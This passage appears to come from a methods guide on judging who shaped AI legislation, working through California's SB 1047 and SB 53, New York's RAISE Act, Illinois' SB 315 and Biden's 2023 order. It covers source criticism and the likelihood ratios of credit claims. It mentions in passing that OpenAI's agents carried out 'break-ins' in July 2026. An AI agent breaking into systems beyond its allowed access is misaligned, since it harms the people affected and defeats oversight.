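The table applies five checks to the line in Workday's template that most worried critics. The line limits the rules to tools built or modified "to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision", so an employer could avoid the rules by saying that a human decides. Versions of the line appeared in bills in at least six states. A bill that copied only this line would have been nine sentences short of the threshold in the ACLU and Brown study.

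| Check | How to carry it out | The "controlling factor" line |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions | Find the first draft of each document that contains the wording, not just the final text | The six bills date from January and February 2024, but the date on which legislators first saw the template is unknown |
| Rarity of the phrase | Search older bills, company policies and laws on other subjects | Too specific to be general boilerplate, though earlier AI bills may contain it |
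| Direction of copying | Look for leftover terms, broken cross-references and earlier drafts | Unsettled, because some bills from 2023 already resembled the template |
| Who held the pen | Ask the drafter who supplied the words, whether anybody requested them and what was already decided | Maroney received the template, and Workday said it had contributed to the California bill |
| Whether the clause has effect | Work out what it changes in practice, and whether the bill became law | Critics thought it could exempt most employers, but only an enacted bill could do so |

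On this evidence, Workday very probably influenced the wording of the California and Connecticut bills. The wording of the Illinois and Rhode Island bills could have come second-hand. The wording doesn't show whether any of these legislators would otherwise have written a stricter rule. An earlier draft without the line would help establish that, as would an aide who remembers why it was added.

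## Comparing places and years

To judge whether California would have passed an AI law in 2025 without the campaign for one, an investigator can compare it with a state that had no such campaign, or with California in a year when something else was different. The comparison is needed because a dated draft can show where a clause came from but not whether the law would have passed anyway.

### Three ways to build a comparison

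In a most-similar comparison, the investigator picks two cases that are alike in almost everything except the supposed cause, and checks whether the outcomes differ. If two neighbouring states have similar legislatures, governors and industries, but only the one with a campaign passes a law, the campaign probably mattered. This inference depends on the two states having no other important difference, which is rarely true.

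Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels, so the two places may start from different positions. Suppose legislators in one state introduce four AI safety bills in the year before a campaign begins and ten in the year after. In a state with no campaign, the number rises from three to seven. The estimated effect of the campaign is:

(10 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 2 bills

The method assumes that both states would have changed by the same amount without the campaign, and that a campaign in one has no effect on the other.

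When no single place is similar enough, an investigator can combine several into a stand-in, a method called synthetic control. The investigator gives other states weights that add up to one, so that their weighted average closely follows the real state for years before the campaign. For example, a mix of 50 per cent New York, 30 per cent Illinois and 20 per cent Massachusetts might match California's yearly count of technology bills for the decade before a campaign there. The same mix is then used to estimate California's count in later years without the campaign. This assumes that the old relationship would have continued and that the campaign didn't affect the other states.

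Both numerical methods need something that investigators can measure repeatedly, such as bills or votes. No American state had a frontier AI law before September 2025, so there is no decade of earlier figures to match. Investigators studying the laws themselves must therefore rely mainly on most-similar comparisons.

### Four bills in three states

The best pair to compare comes from California, where Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on the same subject. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. According to the California State Assembly, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training their largest models, keep the ability to shut them down and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent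 of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million model. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 followed. All three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

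| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative sponsors | Wiener | Wiener | Gounardes and Bores | Didech and Edly-Allen |
| Organised supporters and opponents | Economic Security California Action and allies for; 165 companies and organisations against | More than 50 groups for, including unions; nine against or against unless amended | Leading the Future, an industry-funded political committee, against | TechNet, a trade group, against the audits |
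| Company positions | Google, Meta and OpenAI against; Anthropic cautiously for | Anthropic for; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or international rules to be enough | OpenAI wanted it to match SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic for |
| Provisions gained and lost | Lost a new regulatory division and most penalties where no harm had occurred | Gained audits in July and lost them by September; lost protection for contractors | Lost audits; gained wording from SB 53 | Gained yearly independent audits |
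| Result | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Signed, July 2026 |

The company positions on SB 1047 come from Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The count of the bill's opponents comes from the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. The fall from 165 opponents to nine exaggerates the change, because several of the nine are trade associations that represent many companies.

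### From the veto to the signature

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and went to the same governor, and Economic Security California Action campaigned for both. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and SB 53 by 29 to 8. The Assembly's margin grew from 48–16 to 57–7, but either was enough to send the bill to Newsom. The outcomes differed because he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

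A campaign that was active in both years can't by itself explain why the result changed, though it may have been necessary both times. Without SB 1047 to veto, Newsom might never have convened the expert group whose report shaped the next bill.

The most obvious change between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53 is that the second bill was weaker. Newsom objected in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models". But SB 53 has the same focus, since it uses the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom either changed his mind on this point or had never cared much about it. His objection to "stringent standards" is more consistent with his decision to sign SB 53, because that bill lets companies set their own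 standards.

In 2024, though, weakening a bill was not enough to get it signed. That August, legislators dropped a proposed regulatory body from the bill and, as ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported, barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. The cuts may have been too small, or he may also have needed something else, such as advice from experts he had chosen.

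The experts' report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), doesn't argue for or against any particular bill, but Wiener told a hearing that he had incorporated aspects of it into SB 53 (transcript published by CalMatters). If the report's authority had decided what went into the law, its recommendations should have survived even when powerful groups disliked them, but several didn't. In July 2025 an Assembly committee cited the report when it added yearly outside audits from 2030 (California State Assembly record from the time), but the audits had been removed from the bill by early September. The report also favoured protecting contractors who expose dangers, but the final bill left them out.

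The report also cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. Three business associations quoted this passage when they objected to SB 53's revenue threshold, but the threshold stayed. Anthropic cited the report in support of the bill. The report seems to have given both sides arguments without settling the disputed clauses. It may have done more to persuade Newsom to sign, or to let him sign without seeming to reverse himself. The comparison can't separate the report's effect on his decision from that of the weaker text, because both arrived together.

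### Who weakened SB 53?

The Assembly's analysis says that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which is good evidence that lobbying affected the text. It is harder to tell whose lobbying did. The San Francisco Public Press traced the main cuts to amendments on 29 August and 5 September. One of these limited the duty to report the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to thefts that cause injury or death. At least one change did not favour the companies. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 people killed or seriously injured to 50 after the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, questioned the higher figure.

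Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many details, and his staff declined to say who had asked for individual edits. In a second investigation, the San Francisco Public Press requested the legislature's records. It received letters to committees, but the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communication with Wiener or his staff.

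The best testimony concerns the whistleblower clause. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, said that companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm from employees revealing trade secrets, and that Encode took the concern seriously. So a group that claims credit for the law also accepted part of the case for weakening it.

The governor's office took part in those discussions, so there are two possible explanations for the cuts. Companies may have persuaded Wiener directly, or Newsom's staff may have made the cuts a condition of the governor's signature. If his staff did, companies could have persuaded Newsom, or he could have wanted a light law for his own reasons. A dated email listing his office's conditions would distinguish these possibilities better than another comparison of the two bills.

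Newsom's conduct in 2026 adds a third year to the comparison. That November he proposed mandatory outside oversight, baseline safety standards and emergency power for the state to shut down AI systems, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The proposal is close to SB 1047, which he had vetoed, but goes further by giving the state power to shut systems down, rather than only requiring developers to be able to do so. His resistance to strict rules was therefore not fixed. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents that July are an obvious possible reason for the change, but so is his own political position. A reader of *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) suggested that Newsom could sign SB 53 because the veto had already given him a reputation for standing up for innovation.

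### The audit clause in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. As passed, the New York bill carried penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences and required companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Leading the Future then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the bill into line with California's law. City & State New York, as quoted by the San Francisco Public Press, reported that Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53.

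The Public Press concluded that the sponsors had resisted the rewrite and kept their stronger provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the amended New York act as following the same template as California's SB 53. Both can be right, since a law can share California's definitions and still be stricter in places. But the sponsors look less successful when an investigator compares the final law with the bill they first passed rather than with Hochul's draft.

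The clause on outside audits is the most useful one to compare across states. California dropped it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how New York also dropped it after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Illinois enacted it, although TechNet objected there as well, telling a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to Capitol News Illinois. The bill passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, the Daily Herald reported.

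The audit clause may have survived in Illinois because leading companies supported the bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also contained audits, but supported the Illinois bill. This explanation is plausible if trade associations object to audits everywhere and the clause survives only where OpenAI and Anthropic back the bill. But Illinois also acted after two other states had shown that such laws could pass. Governor JB Pritzker also had less to fear from angering the industry, since all five companies covered by SB 53 were in the Bay Area, according to the Public Press. The July break-ins can be ruled out as a cause because Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July and OpenAI revealed the break-ins on 21 July.

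### Why states are poor stand-ins for each other

All three comparison methods need cases that don't influence each other, and these states do. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The bills' shared wording supports their claim, though one co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's expert group and so is partly describing his own influence. New York may also have influenced California, since Wiener broadened SB 53 in July 2025, a month after New York's legislature passed its bill.

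Copying can shrink a campaign's apparent effect as well as inflate it. In the invented example of difference-in-differences, the state without a campaign went from three bills to seven. If one of those seven was copied from the state with the campaign, the rise without copying would have been three, not four. The campaign's true effect would then be three bills instead of two.

A bill's failure in Sacramento can also change what a legislator in Albany or Springfield proposes, even if the two bills share no wording. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that state lawmakers stepped back from broad AI bills after governors vetoed or derailed them, and returned with narrower ones.

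Federal action on AI can affect every state at once. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, describes two failed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, followed by a presidential order in December 2025 and a White House framework in March 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports on a proposal that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. A difference-in-differences comparison can remove the effect of a federal action only if that effect is the same in every state. But the December order threatened to withhold money for high-speed internet, and that money matters more to some states than to others.

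The threat from Washington also gives states a reason to write similar laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three laws let developers meet certain duties by following equivalent federal standards. Legislators who expect a federal law may prefer a bill that is compatible with it, whatever local campaigners want.

Even without these problems, three laws would be too few to identify the cause. An investigator might list six possible causes, each either present or absent: local advocates, company support, a committed legislator, a sympathetic governor, an expert report and a recent alarming event. These make 64 possible combinations, and three states can show at most three of them, so several explanations will fit all three states perfectly.

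### Testing one claim

Someone might claim that in-state advocacy explains which states legislated. A version of this claim that could turn out false is that if organised advocates in California, New York and Illinois had worked on other subjects from January 2024, and nobody had replaced them, at most one of the three states would have had a frontier AI law by the end of July 2026.

A match between the states with advocates and the states with laws is weaker evidence that advocacy mattered if some states copied others. Suppose only five of the fifty states had organised advocates for frontier laws, and the three states with laws, California, New York and Illinois, were all among them. If advocacy had nothing to do with legislation, three states chosen at random would all fall within those five only once in 1,960 times. But if New York and Illinois were following California, only one decision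 was independent, and the chance of a match is five in fifty, or one in ten.

New York's legislature acted before SB 53 passed, so New York did not simply copy California. The evidence therefore amounts to more than one independent case but fewer than three. Selection bias is a larger problem. Advocates go where a legislator is willing to carry a bill and where a law would bind the companies that matter, so California would attract them even if they had no effect there. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 full-time-equivalent people work on AI safety legislation in California, so groups also have to be selective about where they send staff.

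Suppose the chance of finding advocates in all three states is 0.9 if the claim is true. If it is false, the chance might still be 0.7, because advocates would have picked these promising states anyway. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3. The starting probability should be higher for the combined advocates of three states than for a single group, perhaps 30 to 60 per cent. The evidence raises this only to about 36 to 66 per cent, so an evaluator should remain about as unsure as before the comparison.

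The 2024 veto does rule out the stronger claim that advocacy is enough to produce a law. Advocates in California had a committed author and majorities in both chambers, and still lost. States with bills but no law would help test the weaker claim. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a Michigan bill by Sarah Lightner, a Republican, and CSIS lists it alongside the one in Massachusetts. Neither state was among the three with frontier laws in the American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 report. If advocates worked as hard in Michigan and Massachusetts as in New York, their presence doesn't explain why New York got a law first.

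Another problem with the claim is that California's advocates may have mattered most in other states, by helping to produce a text that New York's governor and Illinois' legislators could use. A comparison that credits each state's law to that state's own campaigners would miss this effect.

A better test would use a state where advocates stopped working for reasons unrelated to a bill's prospects. If a state group ran out of money and closed halfway through a session, as the Center for AI Policy did in Washington, D.C., an investigator could compare the progress of the bill it supported with that of similar bills elsewhere. This would still be only one case, but the advocates would not have chosen it.

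## Weighing interviews, leaks, memoirs and court records

The people who negotiated the cuts to SB 53 presumably know who demanded them, but comparing the bill with SB 1047 could not show this. To answer a question like this, an investigator has to rely on what participants said, wrote or let slip, all of which is easy to misread.

### Five questions for any account

Historians call this work source criticism. The main questions are whether the witness was present, when and for whom they recorded the account, what they stood to gain, and whether the account can be checked against a document. Being present makes someone a witness only to what they saw and heard. An aide who sat in on a meeting can report what a lobbyist said there, but can only guess whether it changed the minister's mind.

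| Kind of account | What it can show well | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes of the time | What the writer thought before anyone knew the result | Shorthand, and only one person's view |
| Sworn testimony | Answers to hostile questions, with a penalty for lying | Often years late, from people with a lot to lose |
| Leaked draft | What somebody proposed, and by what date | The leaker had a reason, and later versions may differ |
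| Lobbying disclosure | Who paid whom to lobby, and on which subjects | Rarely what the lobbyist asked for or what the official replied |
| Files from an information request | Hiring, payments and meetings | Agencies can withhold their internal deliberations |
| Anonymous briefing | Details that nobody will give by name | Readers can't tell what the source saw or wanted |
| Interview | Reasons and sequence, with follow-up questions | The witness has had time to tidy the story |
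| Memoir | How one participant connects many events | The writer knows how it all turned out |

No fixed ranking of these sources works, because the same source can be excellent on one question and nearly useless on another. The Ringer (2026), reporting on the trial over OpenAI's later change of structure, quotes an email Sam Altman sent in September 2017 to Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main donor: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The email is close to conclusive evidence of what Altman told Musk, but weak evidence of what he thought, because he was writing to a man whose money OpenAI needed. A memoir Altman wrote decades later would be a worse source for the wording, but it could be a better one for his thinking if he admitted something embarrassing in it.

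### Who knew what about Biden's AI order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Published accounts of its origins name company executives, outside experts, a think tank, foundation-funded staff, a former president and a Tom Cruise film.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work, is the best-placed witness. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a 2023 profile, draws on two interviews with him. Reed said that a meeting that spring with Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of social media companies, had hardened his belief that generative AI would shake American life. Reed is the best source on his own beliefs, but his account implies that he already held this one before the meeting, and he had helped set up the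 nonprofit in 2018. Tim Wu, a former White House colleague, recalls Reed handing him a card in early 2021 that listed technology problems, with AI last. If Wu remembers correctly (the card itself would settle it), Reed had AI on his agenda well before ChatGPT appeared.

The experts may have had more effect on what worried Biden most. They told Reed that software could soon mimic a voice from three seconds of speech, and Reed gave the same figure when he later described Biden's alarm to the Associated Press (Boak and O'Brien 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). This is weak evidence of the experts' influence at most, since Reed could have picked up the figure elsewhere.

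The companies' part is easier to document. In May the White House told the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic to return within a month with ideas for rules. It announced voluntary commitments in July, and Boak and O'Brien report that the order built on them. They also report significant pressure from labor and civil rights groups, which is a rival explanation for the order's labor and civil rights provisions.

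Participants' accounts from the week of the signing need more caution, because the White House was presenting its own achievement. An aide to Barack Obama told ABC News that the former president had assisted with the plan. The headline of the ABC article, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023), uses the word "draft", but the activities described in the article are conversations with industry leaders, members of Congress and academics, and with Biden over lunch in June. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, called Obama's advice "critical". He was in a position to know, but he had little reason to withhold a compliment from a former president of his own party.

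News reports exaggerated a film's role in Biden's AI order. Reed, who watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David, said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, he saw "plenty more to worry about". Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's rogue AI "helped inspire" the order, and the radio station WFMK called the order "partially inspired" by it. Both relied on Reed's one sentence, in which he described Biden as concerned before seeing the film. The dates support Reed's account, since the film came out in July and Biden had seen ChatGPT and faked videos of himself in April.

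### What the critics could know

Most claims about outside money come from people who were not in the White House. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a large think tank, had played a key role in drafting the order. The story, summarised in the news digest Best of AI, relied on an AI researcher and a recording. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

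Senator Ted Cruz repeated the charge in a letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz opposed the order and wrote the letter less than two months before a presidential election. Its three main statements about RAND's role in the drafting all cite the same Politico article, so the letter is less well documented than it looks. Cruz then asks RAND to explain its role "in detail", which suggests that he did not have RAND's drafts.

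The letter adds one comparison of its own, between the order and a RAND official's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The order contains all six recommendations that the official, Jeff Alstott, had made. This does not prove that his testimony influenced the order, because he testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed it, and may have been recommending measures he knew were already in a draft. The letter also doesn't say how many recommendations from other witnesses ended up in the order.

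Even so, the critics were right that RAND contributed to the order. According to the letter, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped, and a spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported "substantial" written drafts. An evaluator can safely accept that RAND supplied ideas for parts of the order, since both sides say so, and treat the amount as unsettled. A dated RAND draft would show whose wording survived, but not who decided to require the reports.

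The evidence about foundation-funded staff bears less directly on the order. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) identified AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through another nonprofit, the Horizon Institute. They worked mainly in Congress and think tanks, with some in three federal departments. This is good evidence of access to people writing AI bills but weak evidence of influence on the order, which was written under Reed in the West Wing.

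The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on files obtained through an information request. According to the files, Matheny, while serving in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. These are authentic records of a hiring arrangement, but the headline claims much more than they show, and the article itself includes the caveat that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views. Its main policy example is the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, sixteen months before the order.

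Buchanan told the paper that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He gave a longer account in late 2025 in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with many of the strengths and faults of a memoir. He is openly proud of the chip controls and says that events have borne out what he believed in 2021. Hindsight could easily have made that memory more flattering, but he points to a publicly available article from 2020 in which he urged Washington to concentrate on computing power. He also says he deserves no credit for the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chip factories, and that makes the credit he does take a little more believable. He says much less about the 2023 order.

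Taken together, these accounts support the view that Reed and Biden already wanted an order, that it built partly on what the companies had accepted, and that RAND helped to shape some provisions. They don't establish that any outside group was necessary for the order.

### Greg Brockman's journal

Most of the witnesses to the Biden order spoke for publication. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a journal that he did not expect outsiders to read. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued Brockman and Altman, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable purpose by building a for-profit company. His lawyers obtained the journal through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents.

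Brockman's private journal matters because it differs from what others told Musk at the time. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, wrote to him that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. Two months later Brockman wrote in the journal, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", adding that it would be "a lie" if they converted three months later. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge cited both texts in January 2026 when she sent the case to a jury.

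It also records a motive that an official history would probably leave out. In August 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" In May 2026 he testified that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, Local News Matters reported. By then he was a defendant with a fortune at risk, and his stake was worth close to $30 billion. The entry is therefore better evidence of what he wanted in 2017 than the testimony he gave almost nine years later.

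It is harder to say how far the journal supports Musk's case, because his lawyers chose what to quote. OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026), and they show that Musk's filing reversed his position by cutting a quotation short. The filing said he insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes of that call, Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp", both of which are types of for-profit company.

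Another quotation keeps more of its value as evidence when read in context. The filing used Brockman's remark that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, and "pretty morally bankrupt", as evidence of a hidden plan. In the full entry, the remark follows a friendly meeting with Musk and reads like a reason against converting without him. According to trial notes by the reporter Elizabeth Lopatto (2026), Brockman testified that it related to a discussion about removing Musk from the board. The remark still suggests that Brockman had thought about taking the non-profit from Musk, since people seldom warn themselves against something they have never considered.

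OpenAI also quoted selectively. Its extract omits a passage, marked only by a bracketed ellipsis, and comes with the company's own commentary. The longer text doesn't always help OpenAI. It contains the line "the true answer is that we want him out", which is absent from the quotations in Musk's filing that OpenAI reprinted beside it. It also complicates the argument that OpenAI had to change its structure to raise money. Brockman thought they needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", though in the same entry he worried about how a nonprofit could ever raise billions.

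Press reports added another layer of selection. Xu Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, included Brockman's testimony that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, covering the same day, wrote that Brockman asked himself the question in the title only days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. An investigator would need the date and wording of that assurance to choose between the two accounts. The Zilis email can't be the assurance, because it came in September and the diary entry is from August.

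A rough calculation shows how much selection matters. Suppose a founder's journal has 500 entries, and each entry has a 2 per cent chance of sounding greedy if the founder is greedy and a 0.5 per cent chance if the founder is ordinary. If an investigator picks one entry at random and it sounds greedy, the likelihood ratio in favour of greed is 4. If a lawyer reads all 500 and produces the one that sounds greediest, the ratio is barely above 1, because an ordinary founder has a 92 per cent chance of having written at least one greedy-sounding entry. The number of such entries would be far more informative (about ten for a greedy founder, two or three for an ordinary one), but neither side in a lawsuit has much reason to supply a fair count.

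The trial did not resolve the question of motive, because the jury never ruled on the merits. Fortune (2026) reported that it found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Even a ruling on Brockman's motives would not have established what caused the change. Musk had favoured some kind of for-profit company in 2017, so OpenAI might well have adopted one even if Brockman had never thought about a billion dollars.

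### Interviewing people who took part

Elite interviewing, which means interviewing decision-makers, lets researchers ask about what the documents omit. The main difficulty is choosing whom to interview, because the group under evaluation will suggest people friendly to it. Researchers do better to start with a list of everyone who had a hand in the decision. The profile of Reed supplies much of that list for the Biden order. He chaired a meeting on AI, scheduled three times a week, whose regular attendees included the president's advisers on economics, national security, science and relations with Congress.

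The list of interviewees should include people who opposed the change or wanted a weaker one, such as the economic officials who worried that rules would smother American companies. People who lost an argument often remember which point beat them, and have no reason to flatter the winners. But they may exaggerate an outsider's influence to make their defeat look illegitimate, so their testimony needs checking too.

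The interviewer should ask about the decision before naming the group. For RAND, that means asking when the reporting requirement first appeared in a draft, what the previous draft said, who objected and what would have happened if the objection had succeeded. Suppose 60 per cent of those involved would mention RAND unprompted if its draft was the source of the requirement, and 10 per cent would if it wasn't. An unprompted mention then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the interviewer first asks "How important was RAND?", perhaps 90 per cent would call it important if its draft was the source. Perhaps 60 per cent would do so even if it wasn't, out of politeness or because they had read the Politico story, which lowers the ratio to 1.5.

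Each witness should also explain how they know, as this is the best protection against counting one source several times. The day before Biden signed, an official briefed reporters on a conference call, and the White House required them not to name the official. Four newspapers quoting "an administration official" the next morning could therefore all be quoting one person. *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) cites five unnamed people who described a draft of President Trump's 2026 order. They spoke around the time industry officials began receiving details, so some of them may have been passing on the same briefing.

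### What secrecy does to the evidence

Even a careful interviewer works from a skewed sample, because a secret comes out only if somebody wants it to. Suppose ten organisations each get a clause into a rule, eight quietly and two after making an enemy inside the government. If a quiet success has a 5 per cent chance of leaking and a contested one has a 50 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of the leaks will concern the two contested ones. An investigator who relied on leaks would wrongly conclude that organisations usually make enemies in government when they influence a rule.

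RAND may look more important than the companies partly because one of its emails leaked. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". Politico got the email anyway, and RAND confirmed it but said the proposal was not final. The published accounts quote no comparable email from the four companies that answered the White House's request for ideas that spring. The companies may have asked for less, or their messages may have stayed private. A leaked proposal also need not have succeeded, and Biden's order required developers to submit reports but not to obtain licences.

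Some of the missing evidence will become available later. Biden's White House records open to information requests in January 2030, five years after he left office, although officials can still withhold some of them. But exposure also discourages people from keeping records. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give parts of Brockman's journal to newspapers and authors suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). After Brockman testified, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* advised readers never to write a diary in a Google Doc. If executives take that advice, future investigators will have to rely on emails written for other people to read.

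## Discounting claims and denials of credit

When diaries and emails stay private, an investigator has to rely mainly on what the parties say in public about who deserves credit. They would have said much of it whatever had really happened. Meyer (2000), in *Claiming Credit*, regards taking credit as an essential part of politics and tries to explain why some movements get it and others don't. If some movements are simply better at claiming credit, a group's reputation for winning partly reflects that skill.

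### Who gains from a claim or a denial

Campaign groups have the most obvious motive to claim credit, because donors pay for results. CeSIA's co-founder Charbel-Raphael wrote in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that its website is "a showcase of impact and projects to maximize credentials". Few organisations admit this, but most advocacy websites probably serve the same purpose.

Insiders often have the opposite motive, to understate their influence. A minister who adopts an adviser's clause usually wants it to look like the minister's own idea, and is unlikely to consult the adviser again if the adviser boasts about it. Insiders may also play down their role in self-defence. RAND described its help with President Biden's AI order as initial recommendations, which may be exactly right or may be the least damaging way to put it. An organisation can also claim credit privately to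 a donor and deny it in public, so an evaluator who can obtain a grant application should compare it with the organisation's public statements.

Politicians want credit for popular measures. By praising his own expert group, Governor Newsom kept much of the credit for SB 53 in his office. Companies tend to prefer saying they chose a change to saying they were forced into it, because admitting that a protest worked invites another. But when a change annoys customers or shareholders, a company may prefer to blame a regulator.

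Opponents sometimes credit a movement in order to attack it. A secretive, well-funded network is easier to attack than an official who thought a rule was sensible, so Senator Cruz had a reason to describe RAND's part in the Biden order as large. Statements by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others about the White House order of June 2026 need checking for similar motives.

### How much to discount

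A claim is informative only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose a campaign group claims credit 90 per cent of the time when its work mattered and 60 per cent of the time when it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a claim of credit raises a 20 per cent probability that the work mattered to only about 27 per cent.

The table does the same calculation for other speakers, always starting from 20 per cent. All the probabilities are invented.

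| Statement | Chance of it if the campaign or adviser mattered | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group claims credit | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Campaign group says nothing | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Discreet adviser claims credit | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 56% |
| Discreet adviser says nothing | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 19% |
| Company denies that the campaign mattered | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 19% |
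| Company admits that it did | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 56% |
| Opponent blames the campaign | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 26% |

When a group readily claims credit, its silence tells an evaluator more than its claims do. A discreet adviser's silence tells the evaluator less than a claim would, so a funder who reads silence as failure will be unfair to people who work in private. The company's denial is almost no evidence, because the company would have denied the campaign's influence whether or not the campaign had any.

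None of this requires anyone to lie, because people tend to overrate their own part in events.

An evaluator can estimate the 60 per cent figure from the group's record. Suppose the group matters in a fifth of the outcomes in its field and claims credit for 90 per cent of those. If, in its annual reports, it claims a part in two-thirds of all the outcomes, it must also be claiming about 60 per cent of those where it didn't matter. If it claimed only 22 per cent of all the outcomes, it would be claiming about 5 per cent of those where it didn't matter. Its next claim would then have a likelihood ratio of 18 and would raise the probability that it mattered from 20 per cent to 82 per cent. A group that wants people to believe it about its real successes has a selfish reason to leave out the doubtful ones.

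An opponent who learned of the group's influence from its annual report adds nothing to the group's own claim.

### The exchange over CeSIA

Charbel-Raphael opened his 2026 post with fourteen outcomes in AI governance and asked readers if they knew who was behind them. The outcomes included convincing Rishi Sunak about AI risk, negotiating the Seoul commitments and briefing the American administration after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He wrote that CeSIA had taken part in some, that he had guesses about many others, and that he didn't really know about many, but he was sure they had not happened by luck.

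A colleague objected that outside pressure might have created the conditions that let insiders push for change. Charbel-Raphael partly agreed, but added that somebody "still had to walk through" the doors it opened. In the comments, a reader who works in French AI policy said the outcomes seemed unlikely to have come from anything CeSIA did. The reader also thought Charbel-Raphael should have given his own "I don't really know" more prominence.

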